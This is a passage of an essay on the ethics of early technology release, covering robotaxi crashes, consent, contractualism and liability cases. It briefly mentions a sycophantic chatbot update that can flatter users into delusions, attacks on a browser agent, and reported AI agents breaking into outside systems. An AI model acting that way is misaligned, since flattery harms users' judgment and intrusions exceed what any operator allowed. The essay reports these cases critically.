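As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of police or investigators blaming a death on a Waymo's own driving, though people have died in crashes that involved one. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, killing a man in another car. In August 2026, a human-driven SUV hit a man on Maple Avenue in Dallas and threw him into the opposite lane, where he struck a Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). EVWire reports that the man, who died in hospital, hit the left rear of the robotaxi, which had slowed to about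 5 mph and then stopped immediately.

This evidence does not justify blaming Waymo for these deaths. But a comparison made regardless of fault would have to include them, just as it includes crashes in which a human driver was blameless.

### What the comparison has to show

Uber could not have argued that lives saved later would outweigh early deaths in its Tempe tests, because it had no evidence that its software drove more safely than a person, and its test cars didn't replace anyone's driving. Later lives saved could outweigh Elaine Herzberg's death only if the tests made a safer car available sooner. NBC Bay Area notes that Uber sold its self-driving division two years after she died. The buyer may have used some of what Uber had learned, but Uber never ran the driverless fleet it had hoped would save lives.

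Waymo has a much better claim, because its cars already seem to injure fewer people. But its fleet must also replace human driving, and robotaxis add to total driving when they replace a bus trip or a walk, or travel empty between passengers. Waymo replies that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. The threshold is actually higher. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, its cars could drive about five and a half miles for each human mile they replaced before injuries rose.

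A good average safety record still doesn't excuse a fault the company knows about. By October 2025, federal officials were investigating reports that Waymo's cars didn't stop for school buses. On January 12, 2026, one of the cars in Austin prompted a remote worker for help near a stopped school bus. The worker answered "No," and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, the NTSB found. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers did no better that day. But Austin's school district had been reporting such incidents since the start of the school year, and Waymo could fix the fault in its whole fleet, which nobody can do for human drivers. If one of its cars killed a child this way, the relevant comparison would therefore be with a Waymo that stops for school buses rather than with a human driver.

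A crash in Santa Monica later that month is harder to judge. A child stepped out from behind a tall SUV, and a Waymo braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, according to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The child reported minor injuries. Waymo said that, by its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. That may well be true of a driver going the same speed as the Waymo when the child appeared, but the car was outside an elementary school, and a cautious driver might already have been going more slowly. The NTSB opened an investigation into the probable cause.

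Total deaths can also fall while deaths in one group rise. Suppose a new car reduces deaths among people in vehicles from 100 to 30 but raises deaths among pedestrians from 20 to 30. Total deaths halve, but walking becomes more dangerous. Waymo's figures show no sign of this, since pedestrians are among those who benefit most. But even if every group benefits, the person a robotaxi kills in 2027 will not be one of the people robotaxis save in 2050. Defenders of early release can reply that delay also leads to deaths that a safer car would have prevented. This is a good answer to anyone who treats waiting as harmless, but whether early release is fair to the person killed depends on more than the total number of deaths.

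### How Cruise lost its permit

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, relied heavily on the comparison with human drivers. In April 2023 it reported that over its first million driverless miles its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in similar conditions, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. That July it took out full-page newspaper advertisements with the headline "Humans are terrible drivers".

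On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran her over. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise told reporters about the other driver and its own car's braking, but left out the dragging. The next day its employees met regulators and tried to show them the full video, but a poor internet connection interrupted it. The employees knew about the dragging and didn't mention it. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, didn't find that they had set out to deceive anyone, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report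 about the crash.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Within days the company stopped driverless operations everywhere, and its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business.

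Cruise's statistics may have been accurate, but they covered too few miles to be useful for measuring deaths. At the US death rate, human drivers would have killed about 0.01 people over a million miles. The statistics also measured how often its cars crashed, while the worst injuries may have come from what this car did after the crash. In the 2026 Dallas crash, a human driver's car also knocked a pedestrian toward a robotaxi, but that robotaxi stopped and stayed where it was.

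People could have forgiven Cruise for a rare and bizarre crash that a human driver had started, but the company's safety figures were much harder to trust once it had left out the worst part of what happened. A company that asks the public to accept some deaths because its average safety record is good has to be especially honest about individual crashes, since the public relies on it for much of the data behind that average.

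The backlash that Kalra feared did not stop the whole industry. Uber gave up its program and General Motors closed Cruise, but Waymo kept driving in San Francisco and expanded to other cities. So far, the loss of public trust has hurt individual companies more than the technology. That weakens the argument that a careful company should be held back because a crash might turn people against all driverless cars. A serious failure at Waymo could still do wider damage, because the public's confidence now rests largely on that company's record.

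## Who consents to the risk

A release that saves lives overall can still endanger people who never agreed to it. Agreement matters because it changes what one person may do to another. Surgery, for example, is usually an assault if the patient hasn't agreed to it.

Valid consent has four parts. Someone must disclose the risk, and the person who will bear it must understand it. That person must also agree voluntarily, without pressure and with a tolerable alternative, and must be free to withdraw if the risk is ongoing. The definition that accompanies the EU AI Act's *Article 61* similarly requires a "freely given, specific, unambiguous and voluntary" agreement from someone who has learned everything relevant to the decision.

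### Four groups at risk

| Group | Disclosure | Understanding | Voluntariness | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who accept terms | Usually general | Poor, since few read the terms | Good, unless an employer or school requires the product | Easy |
| Vehicle operators | Training and briefings | Better than the other groups' | Limited by the need for a wage | Possible, but it costs them the job |
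| Bystanders | News reports at most | Little | None | Only by avoiding the area |
| People affected by what a chatbot tells someone else | None | None | None | None |

Users choose to use a service, but that doesn't mean they agree to each new version of it. OpenAI didn't ask ChatGPT users before giving them a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. In a drug trial, by contrast, researchers who discover a new risk are supposed to tell participants, who can then reconsider taking part. The freedom to quit also works badly as a protection when the product affects the user's judgment. For example, someone whom a flattering chatbot has convinced of a delusion has little reason to stop talking to it.

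Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in Uber's fatal Tempe crash, knew more about the risk than most users do. The NTSB found that Uber trained her for encounters with jaywalkers and briefed operators on software changes at every shift. She signed a statement that she had read and would follow the rules for using the company's cars. She also signed a nondisclosure agreement and gave Uber permission to film her. Judging by their titles, these documents covered her duties to Uber more than the ways its software might fail.

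Vasquez was an hourly worker with no other job, and she had left her previous one because she wanted full-time work. Four months after she started, Uber changed the job by removing the second person from her car. She could have quit, but someone else would then have taken her seat. According to the NTSB, it was only after the crash that Uber introduced a procedure that let any employee ask it to suspend testing over a safety concern. Vasquez could also accept the risk only for herself, not for the people outside the car.

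Elaine Herzberg, whom the car killed, was one of those people. Accounts differ on whether Uber and the state had told the public about the tests. ABC15 reported on emails, first published by The Guardian, indicating that Uber began testing on Arizona's public roads in August 2016 without informing the public. The governor's office called the story completely false. Gizmodo reported that a spokesman defended the office by citing a local newspaper article from that month, which mentioned that self-driving cars were already on the state's roads.

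The tests were publicly known by March 2018, but Herzberg would not have learned from a general news story that the car's software wasn't designed to expect people outside crosswalks. She couldn't easily have avoided the cars either. If Uber's 50,000 trips around its Tempe loop were spread evenly over the 19 months after August 2016, a test car passed any given point on the loop about 86 times a day. The fire department said Herzberg had no home address, so she may not have been able to stay indoors.

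People affected by someone else's chatbot usually don't know there is anything to consent to. When the lawyer Steven Schwartz chose to research a case with ChatGPT, he also put his client at risk. A wife may never learn that a chatbot encouraged her husband to stop taking his medication. Books and newspapers also give bad advice, and nobody asks a reader's family for permission to print them, which is a good reason not to demand consent from everyone a chatbot might affect. But a chatbot's maker can find out what it tells people and change it, which a publisher can't do with a book it has sold, so the maker has less excuse for leaving a known fault in place.

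### New technology as a social experiment

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger's 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering* describes engineering as a form of social experimentation. Engineers can't fully predict how a new product will affect the people around it, so they partly find out by releasing it. Martin and Schinzinger concluded that the people exposed should give informed consent, much as patients do in a drug trial.

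They realized that engineers can't always identify everyone a technology might affect, so they proposed consent by proxy for such cases. The developers would publish, in understandable language, the information a rational person would need. A group representing people with similar interests, concerns and exposure would then consent for them.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, agrees that releasing a new technology is an experiment but doesn't think individual consent can make it acceptable. Many technological risks are collective. A chemical plant that might explode endangers nearby residents whether or not they agreed to it, so requiring every resident's consent would let any one of them block the plant, however much good it would do. Van de Poel takes this objection from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson.

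Consent by proxy doesn't solve the problem. If the representatives must be unanimous, one of them can still block everything, and if a majority is enough, the people they outvote haven't consented. With a really new technology, the information a rational person would need to consent may also not exist yet, whereas drug researchers usually know at least what kinds of harm are possible.

Van de Poel therefore went back to the principles behind consent. He read three codes for research on people: the Nuremberg Code, written after the Nazi experiments; the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki; and the Common Rule, a set of US regulations. He sorted their articles under four principles of medical ethics and adapted them to technology, which gave him 16 conditions.

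| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | There is no other reasonable way to learn the risks and benefits. Someone monitors the data and risks while respecting privacy. The organizers can and will change or stop the experiment. They contain the risks as far as reasonably possible, scale up deliberately, keep the setup flexible so that society isn't locked in, and avoid undermining resilience. |
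| Doing good | It is reasonable to expect social benefits. Everyone knows who is responsible for what. |
| Respecting autonomy | The subjects are informed. Democratically legitimized bodies approve the experiment. The subjects can influence it and can withdraw. |
| Justice | Vulnerable people are left out, get extra protection or particularly benefit. Hazards and benefits are fairly distributed. Harm is reversible or, if that is impossible, the victims get compensation. |

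Van de Poel replaces individual consent with democratic approval. He recognized that a majority could use this approval to sacrifice a few people for everyone else, and his other conditions on autonomy and justice are meant to prevent that.

Van de Poel's condition that people can withdraw from an experiment may bring back the problem he was trying to solve, that a single person can block it. If the only way to exclude a resident from a road test is to remove the cars, any resident can stop the test by withdrawing. Van de Poel could reply that his conditions are obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, rather than a checklist. But then a company could claim that its own project is one of the exceptions.

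Philosophical Disquisitions' *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016) similarly asks whether developers may discard some conditions in the name of progress. It also doubts that makers of social networks or virtual reality headsets would ever take a gradual, experimental approach. Two years before the Tempe crash, it described self-driving cars as the only field where that approach was clearly taking hold.

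Uber's tests did poorly on these conditions. Uber could have found the software's main fault more safely on a closed course, and it neither monitored its operators properly nor separated responsibility for safety from responsibility for operations. People who walked along the route at night had no say in the tests, and some of them were probably homeless. In Uber's favor, it was reasonable to expect that self-driving cars might eventually benefit the public. Uber could also stop the tests quickly, as it did the day after Herzberg died.

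Anthropic treated the users of its first browser agent preview, in August 2025, much better. They could look up how often attacks had succeeded in tests and stop using the agent whenever they liked. Anthropic also kept the first group small. But no public body approved the preview. People who had emailed one of those users also had no say in whether an agent could read their messages, even though nobody could have made a message private again if an attacker had stolen it.

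### Bystanders in medical research

The codes that van de Poel studied deal mostly with research subjects. The Common Rule, for example, requires ethics committees to weigh the risks to subjects against the expected benefits, but a person who catches an infection from a volunteer isn't normally a subject.

Researchers have considered deliberately infecting volunteers with the Zika virus to help test vaccines. Zika is usually mild in adults but can severely damage a fetus, and a volunteer could pass it on through sex or a mosquito bite. Because others might suffer the worst harm, the volunteers' consent couldn't settle whether the studies were ethical. In 2017 an ethics panel convened by US research institutes advised against such studies for the time being, largely because of the risk to other people.

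HIV researchers face the same problem in studies where participants stop taking their medication so doctors can see whether an experimental treatment controls the virus. The virus can rebound, and doctors have reported at least two cases in which a participant's sexual partner became infected.

In 2018 Seema Shah, Jonathan Kimmelman and colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that ethics committees should examine these risks to bystanders too. Researchers should reduce the risks where they can, and the study's value should justify any that remain.

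How researchers can protect bystanders depends on whether they can identify them. They can warn a participant's regular partner and offer preventive drugs, but they can't ask everyone an infected mosquito might bite, so they have to keep infected volunteers away from mosquitoes. Similarly, a company can't ask every pedestrian, so it has to contain the risk. Uber did this after the crash by testing on a short loop at low speed.

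### What Arizona agreed to

If individuals can't consent, perhaps their elected government can do it for them. Uber had this kind of permission in Arizona. In August 2015, Governor Doug Ducey issued an executive order telling state agencies to take any steps necessary to support self-driving tests. 12 News reported that Ducey, after promising "hassle-free" testing, welcomed a truckload of Uber's cars to the Capitol just before Christmas 2016. He told reporters that Arizona wanted Uber even if California didn't.

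The order required someone, inside the car or elsewhere, to be able to direct the car if necessary. It didn't oblige the transportation department to require applications. It created an oversight committee, but the committee's job was to advise on how best to "advance" testing.

Ducey replaced these rules on March 1, 2018, 17 days before Herzberg's death. Under the new order, companies testing cars with nobody inside had to submit a written statement about safety and legal compliance, but the state had no process for verifying it. Companies with a person in the car only had to follow existing laws and regulations, so Uber submitted no statement.

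The NTSB found that there was "no Federal oversight" of self-driving tests at the time. NHTSA had published 12 safety topics and encouraged developers to assess themselves, but neither was compulsory. After the crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the assessments mandatory and evaluate them. NHTSA (2020) declined because developers didn't agree on how to judge such information and because it thought a voluntary approach would work faster. The NTSB also urged Arizona to require companies to apply for permission to test and to include a plan for managing the risks in their applications.

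Pennsylvania's stricter rules of July 2018 required companies testing on roads with speed limits above 25 mph to put a second person in the car or submit a more demanding driver training plan for review. Uber's arrangement in Tempe, with one operator at 45 mph, would have required that review. Pennsylvania might still have approved it, but an official would have had a reason to ask why one person was enough.

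Arizona's permission had some democratic weight. Ducey, an elected governor, openly supported the tests and suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and voters reelected him later in 2018. But voters choose a governor for many reasons, and the state legislature had not passed a law on self-driving cars. More importantly, the state knew almost nothing about how Uber was managing the risk and never asked for the information it needed. It therefore couldn't give informed consent for its residents, just as a patient can't validly consent to an operation without learning what it involves.

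### Consultation, imagined consent and fair shares

Consulting people gives them influence without letting each of them block a project. When American doctors test emergency treatments on patients who are too badly injured to consent, they sometimes have to consult the communities where the trial will take place and announce it publicly beforehand. In a trial of the blood substitute PolyHeme in the 2000s, people could opt out by wearing a special bracelet.

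This precedent is only partly useful for road tests. The emergency rules apply to patients who are already in mortal danger and whom the treatment might help. Road tests create the danger to pedestrians, who can't opt out by wearing a bracelet. Consultation could still have helped Uber, because local people may well have known that pedestrians crossed at the median where Herzberg did.

Some defenders of early release skip consultation and ask what reasonable people would have agreed to. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He was right, but an imagined agreement can still be a useful test of a plan if the imagined people know the facts. A company can't use their consent to the general idea to defend details it left out. Tempe's residents might well have accepted careful tests of a technology that could later save lives. They would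 have had much less reason to accept a car that held back its emergency braking and relied on one operator whom nobody was checking.

It also matters who gets the benefits. A town that accepts noise and danger from an airport may get jobs and convenient flights in return. Residents of Tempe might eventually have had cheap driverless taxis, but Uber stopped testing there right after the crash and closed its Tempe operation two months later. Even if a project benefits a town overall, it may help people who ride in cars while endangering people who walk.

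### Europe's rules for real-world tests

The EU AI Act requires consent for some AI tests. Article 60 of the Act applies when a company tests a high-risk AI system on people before putting it on the market. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and some kinds of police work. The company must submit a plan to a national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.

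A test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it explains why. Participants must give informed consent and can leave at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement tests don't require consent when asking for it would make the test impossible, but they must then have no negative effect on participants. The company must report serious incidents, and it must suspend or end the test if it can't reduce the danger immediately. It is also liable for damage under ordinary liability laws.

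Article 61 of the EU AI Act lists what people must be told before they agree to take part in a test, such as its purpose, its expected length and how to have the system's decisions reversed. The list includes "possible inconvenience" but not danger. The Act's definition of informed consent probably covers serious dangers, because it requires telling participants about everything relevant to their decision.

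Bystanders are a bigger problem. The EU AI Act defines a subject as someone who "participates" in the test, a description that hardly fits a pedestrian crossing the road. If the word covered everyone exposed to a test car, the company would need a dated consent document from every passerby, and road tests would be practically impossible. The consent rule therefore probably protects only people who knowingly take part. Yet *Recital 141*, which explains the purpose of these guarantees, refers to the "possible consequences of such testing on individuals", who would naturally include pedestrians. Pedestrians still benefit from the approved plan, the duty to report incidents and the liability rule, but the company doesn't have to ask for their consent.

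The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended Article 60 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU AI Act's new *Article 60a* lets member states set up similar testing schemes for another group of products, including motor vehicles. These schemes must keep the consent rule but can drop Article 60's requirement that a system's decisions be reversible. That makes sense for cars, because a failure to brake can't be reversed. The changes entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and the wider testing rules have applied since August 2.

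The testing rules are therefore in effect in December 2026, but the same regulation postponed the main requirements for finished high-risk systems until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. It also postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so it isn't clear how strictly authorities can enforce Article 60 in the meantime.

Most public betas probably fall outside Article 60, which covers tests before a system is on the market. A company that offers its beta to customers has usually put it on the market already. It is a little perverse that a company needs informed consent to try out a hiring system on 50 volunteers, but may not need anyone's consent to sell the same system as a "preview".

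### When everyone's odds improve and someone still dies

Philosophers disagree about whether improving everyone's prospects is enough to justify a risky policy. Much of their debate starts from T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. This theory, known as contractualism, requires a justification to each person but not their actual consent.

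Scanlon compared people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up. In his best-known example, equipment has fallen on Jones, a technician in a television transmitter room, and he is getting painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon argued that the station must free him no matter how many millions of people are watching, because no single viewer loses nearly as much as Jones suffers.

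It is harder to apply this theory to risk, because a person's objection may look very different before and after the harm. Suppose a city of one million people introduces driverless shuttles that save each resident 10 hours a year. The shuttles are certain to kill exactly one resident in that year, but everyone is equally likely to be the victim and nobody can find out who it will be. If each resident has 40 years left to live, or about 350,000 hours, a one-in-a-million chance of death costs

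350,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.35 hours,

or about 21 minutes. Each resident can therefore expect to come out more than nine and a half hours ahead. An hour of life isn't quite the same thing as an hour of free time, but the residents would still come out ahead if they valued it 25 times as highly.

Johann Frick defends judging such a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. The shuttles are acceptable by that standard because every resident has good reason to want them. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves them all with a permanent limp. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full protection and otherwise fails, so about 1,000 children will probably die. A parent thinking only of their own child could reasonably choose the second vaccine. But if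 we compared individual objections after the outcomes were known, one child's death would outweigh any other child's limp, and we would have to choose the first vaccine.

Critics object on behalf of the person who dies. Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that if we know a policy will kill someone, we should give that person's objection full weight, even if we don't yet know who it is. After the shuttles' first year, one person has lost 40 years of life and every other resident has saved 10 hours. On this view, no resident's 10 hours can outweigh that death, just as no viewer's enjoyment of the match can outweigh Jones's pain. Scanlon at first resisted giving an objection less weight when the harm was unlikely, but he later moved closer to doing so.

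The critics also ask why it should matter whether we know who the victim is. Suppose the shuttles' radio signals will stop one resident's pacemaker, and everyone knows whose. Her prospects are terrible, so under Frick's approach the company may not launch the shuttles, even though the number of deaths and the benefits to everyone else are the same as when nobody knows who the victim is. A company that wanted to launch would have a reason not to find out who is in danger, like the imaginary bus company whose board refused to hear about better brakes.

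Frick gives a partial answer to a related problem, in which a lottery selects a few children for lethal experiments that will save all the others. The lottery improves each child's prospects beforehand, yet almost everyone would call it monstrous. Frick responds that an action with several stages has to be justifiable at every stage, and once the lottery is over, the researchers would have to kill a particular child who no longer has anything to gain. By the same reasoning, a company that learns during a rollout that its product is endangering particular people can't defend continuing by pointing out that they had good odds at the start.

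I think this makes Frick's view more demanding than companies might hope.

An average can hide how a risk affects each person's prospects. Suppose only the 10,000 residents who walk at night are in danger from the shuttles. One of them will still die, so each now has a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. This shortens their expected life by 35 hours in return for 10 hours saved. The city as a whole gains as much as before, but these residents are worse off from the start and can reasonably object before anyone dies.

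Herzberg was in a similar position. Uber's tests in Tempe made it more dangerous to cross Mill Avenue on foot at night, and offered the people who did so at most a distant chance of safer cars. Uber would therefore find it hard to meet even the most permissive standard for imposing risks.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, although other considerations can override it. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. He later added that the people exposed should have as much influence over the risk as possible without losing the benefits that justify it.

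Ordinary driving can meet this condition. You put me in danger when you drive past my house, and I do the same to you. We both benefit from a system in which people can drive, as long as its rules apply to everyone. People who don't drive benefit less, but they still use buses, deliveries and ambulances.

Uber's test cars in Tempe endangered pedestrians, who posed no comparable danger to Uber and had no influence over the tests. The main weakness of Hansson's condition is that it is vague enough to allow a broad defense of such tests. A defender could argue that they belonged to a larger system of innovation that benefits almost everyone, including pedestrians whose lives modern medicine has saved. If the system is large enough, nearly any risk can look like part of a fair exchange. It is more useful to ask what people near the test route get from the tests themselves, and whether the company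 would accept the same risk from somebody else.

### Would requiring consent forbid driving?

Imposing a risk can't always require the consent of everyone exposed, because that rule would forbid driving to work, flying over houses and lighting a gas stove in an apartment building. Van de Poel, Frick and Hansson all accept that some risks are permissible without everyone's consent.

But the objection doesn't show that a company may impose whatever risk it likes. Drivers have to pass a test, carry insurance and obey speed limits, and the police can stop them. These rules partly substitute for consent, which isn't possible here, because they limit the danger and give the public some control over it.

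Defenders of testing self-driving cars on public roads can make a better comparison with learner drivers. Society lets inexperienced teenagers practice on public roads without asking pedestrians, knowing that some of the teenagers will crash. Almost every safe driver was once a learner, so there is no obvious way to have safe drivers without learners. This is a good argument for allowing unfinished self-driving cars on some public roads, but also for treating them like learners, who usually start on quiet streets with an instructor beside them. If the instructor weren't paying attention, we would not say that the pedestrians had accepted the risk.

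## Who is blamed and who is compensated

In Tempe, prosecutors charged only the vehicle operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who was convicted over Elaine Herzberg's death. Uber paid Herzberg's family and faced no charges.

### The case against Vasquez

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office would normally have handled the case, but it had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. To avoid a conflict of interest, it asked Yavapai County to decide on charges. Polk (2019), the Yavapai County attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that Polk's office did not explain this finding. Clearing Uber removed the conflict, so Polk returned the case to Maricopa and recommended that police investigate Vasquez further.

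Polk made this decision eight months before the NTSB finished its investigation and publicly criticized Uber's safety culture. Polk may still have been right about the law. Arizona prosecutors can charge a company, but they usually have to tie the offense to its senior managers, and the gaps in Uber's safeguards came from many separate decisions.

Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Police had called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal (2019), while Vasquez had told them Herzberg "came out of nowhere". Her lawyers said the television show was playing on her own phone while she looked at work messages on another. They also argued that Uber shared the blame because putting her in the car alone had made a crash inevitable. Companies sometimes use the same claim of inevitability to excuse themselves.

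In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanor if she completed probation.

Meyer (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and did not disclose the terms. The family avoided years of litigation, but no jury divided the fault between Vasquez and Uber.

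### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room was misleading, because they had to infer the water level from an auxiliary tank that stayed full. Managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging. Even so, a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have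 been minor "except for human failures".

Vasquez fits the idea less well than the operators at Three Mile Island, who were watching instruments that gave wrong readings. She had a working brake and could have watched the road, but she wasn't watching it. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on her case, questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but the NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds.

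Still, a person can deserve blame and also take blame that belongs to others. Vasquez controlled the brake pedal, but not the software's one-second delay, Volvo's disabled braking system or the decision to leave her without a partner. Other operators had also broken the phone rule, so assigning someone else to her shift would have left much of the danger in place.

### What counts as reasonable care

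To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. The kind of harm must also have been foreseeable. An expected first failure meets that requirement by definition, so the two sides will mostly argue about how much care was reasonable.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for this. Let B be the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Someone who skips the precaution is negligent if

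B < P × L.

If a second vehicle operator costs $30 an hour and the car averages 20 mph, the precaution costs $1.50 a mile. If preventing a death is worth $13 million, roughly the US transportation department's figure, the second operator has to prevent at least one death every 8.7 million miles to justify the cost. Ordinary US traffic kills people only about a tenth that often. A jury might well believe that unfinished software with one distracted operator was dangerous enough to meet that threshold, but Uber's lawyers would have had grounds to argue otherwise.

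Uber would have found it much harder to defend leaving out cheap safeguards. If a camera that chimes when the operator looks away costs five cents a mile, it needs to prevent only one death in 260 million miles to justify its cost. These calculations exclude injuries, and counting them would strengthen the case for both precautions.

Victims can also sue over the product itself. Florida courts accept two tests for a defective design, according to the defense law firm WSHB. A plaintiff can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its risks outweighed its benefits. A maker may also be liable for failing to warn people about a danger.

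A disclaimer is part of a contract, so it can't bind a pedestrian who never accepted it. When a consumer product injures someone, American courts often refuse to enforce disclaimers even against users. A 2024 EU directive covers software put on the market after December 9, 2026, and prevents makers from using contracts to exclude liability for injuries. A clear warning still helps the maker, because a jury may assign more of the fault to a user who ignored it.

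### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a Miami jury divided fault for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. George McGee was driving his Tesla home to Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph, then dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

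The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) states that the car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian. The car gave no audible warning and didn't brake. According to Tesla's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane county road.

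McGee had also received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months, including one on that trip. A strikeout turned Autopilot off, but he could turn it back on by shifting into park and then drive. Tesla recorded this misuse without significantly restricting his access. Uber had similarly filmed its operators but seldom looked at the video.

Tesla had a serious defense because McGee admitted that stopping at signs was his job, and the plaintiffs' experts conceded that his phone might have distracted him even without Autopilot. But McGee testified that he expected the car to brake for a parked vehicle. Judge Beth Bloom ruled that his admission didn't automatically make him solely responsible (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She let the failure-to-warn claim proceed partly because drivers might struggle to find the risks described in a manual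 on the car's touchscreen.

The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, with Tesla responsible for roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that in most states, a driver 67% at fault would have collected nothing. Bystanders can recover because they usually bear none of the fault.

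Dividing the fault can also leave victims without full compensation. McGee's share of the damages was about $86 million, which few drivers could pay. He had already settled for an undisclosed sum.

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible enough to punish. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That cap would reduce Tesla's total bill to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce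 (2026), which also filed a brief supporting Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

Few such cases reach a jury. In June 2026 Tesla settled with the daughter of Johna Story, who was killed in Arizona in 2023 by a car using Full Self-Driving. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that the terms are secret and the federal investigation continues. A private settlement can be best for a family, but the public learns less from it than from a trial.

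### When honest warnings become evidence

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, asking a California judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the industry's own warnings, including Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

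The nonprofits also describe recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they told the court no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products as "inevitable". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported that a day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled. The plaintiffs seek an injunction rather than damages, so a victory would not compensate anyone.

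General warnings like Altman's show that a company foresaw a possible disaster, but not that a particular model is defective. But if plaintiffs can use a chief executive's candid warnings in court, company lawyers will advise other chief executives to keep quiet, and the public would know less about the danger.

Keeping quiet also carries legal risks. A company that sells shares has to tell investors about serious risks, and one that hides a danger from customers can be sued for failure to warn. In Benavides, Tesla's boasts hurt it more than its candor did. The evidence behind the punitive claim included Elon Musk's talk of "superhuman sensors", according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Bloom wrote that a jury could find Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life for the sake of developing their product", as quoted in Value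 the Markets' *Tesla's Autopilot system is in the spotlight at a Miami trial*. The same reasoning could be used against a company that defends early release as a way to learn.

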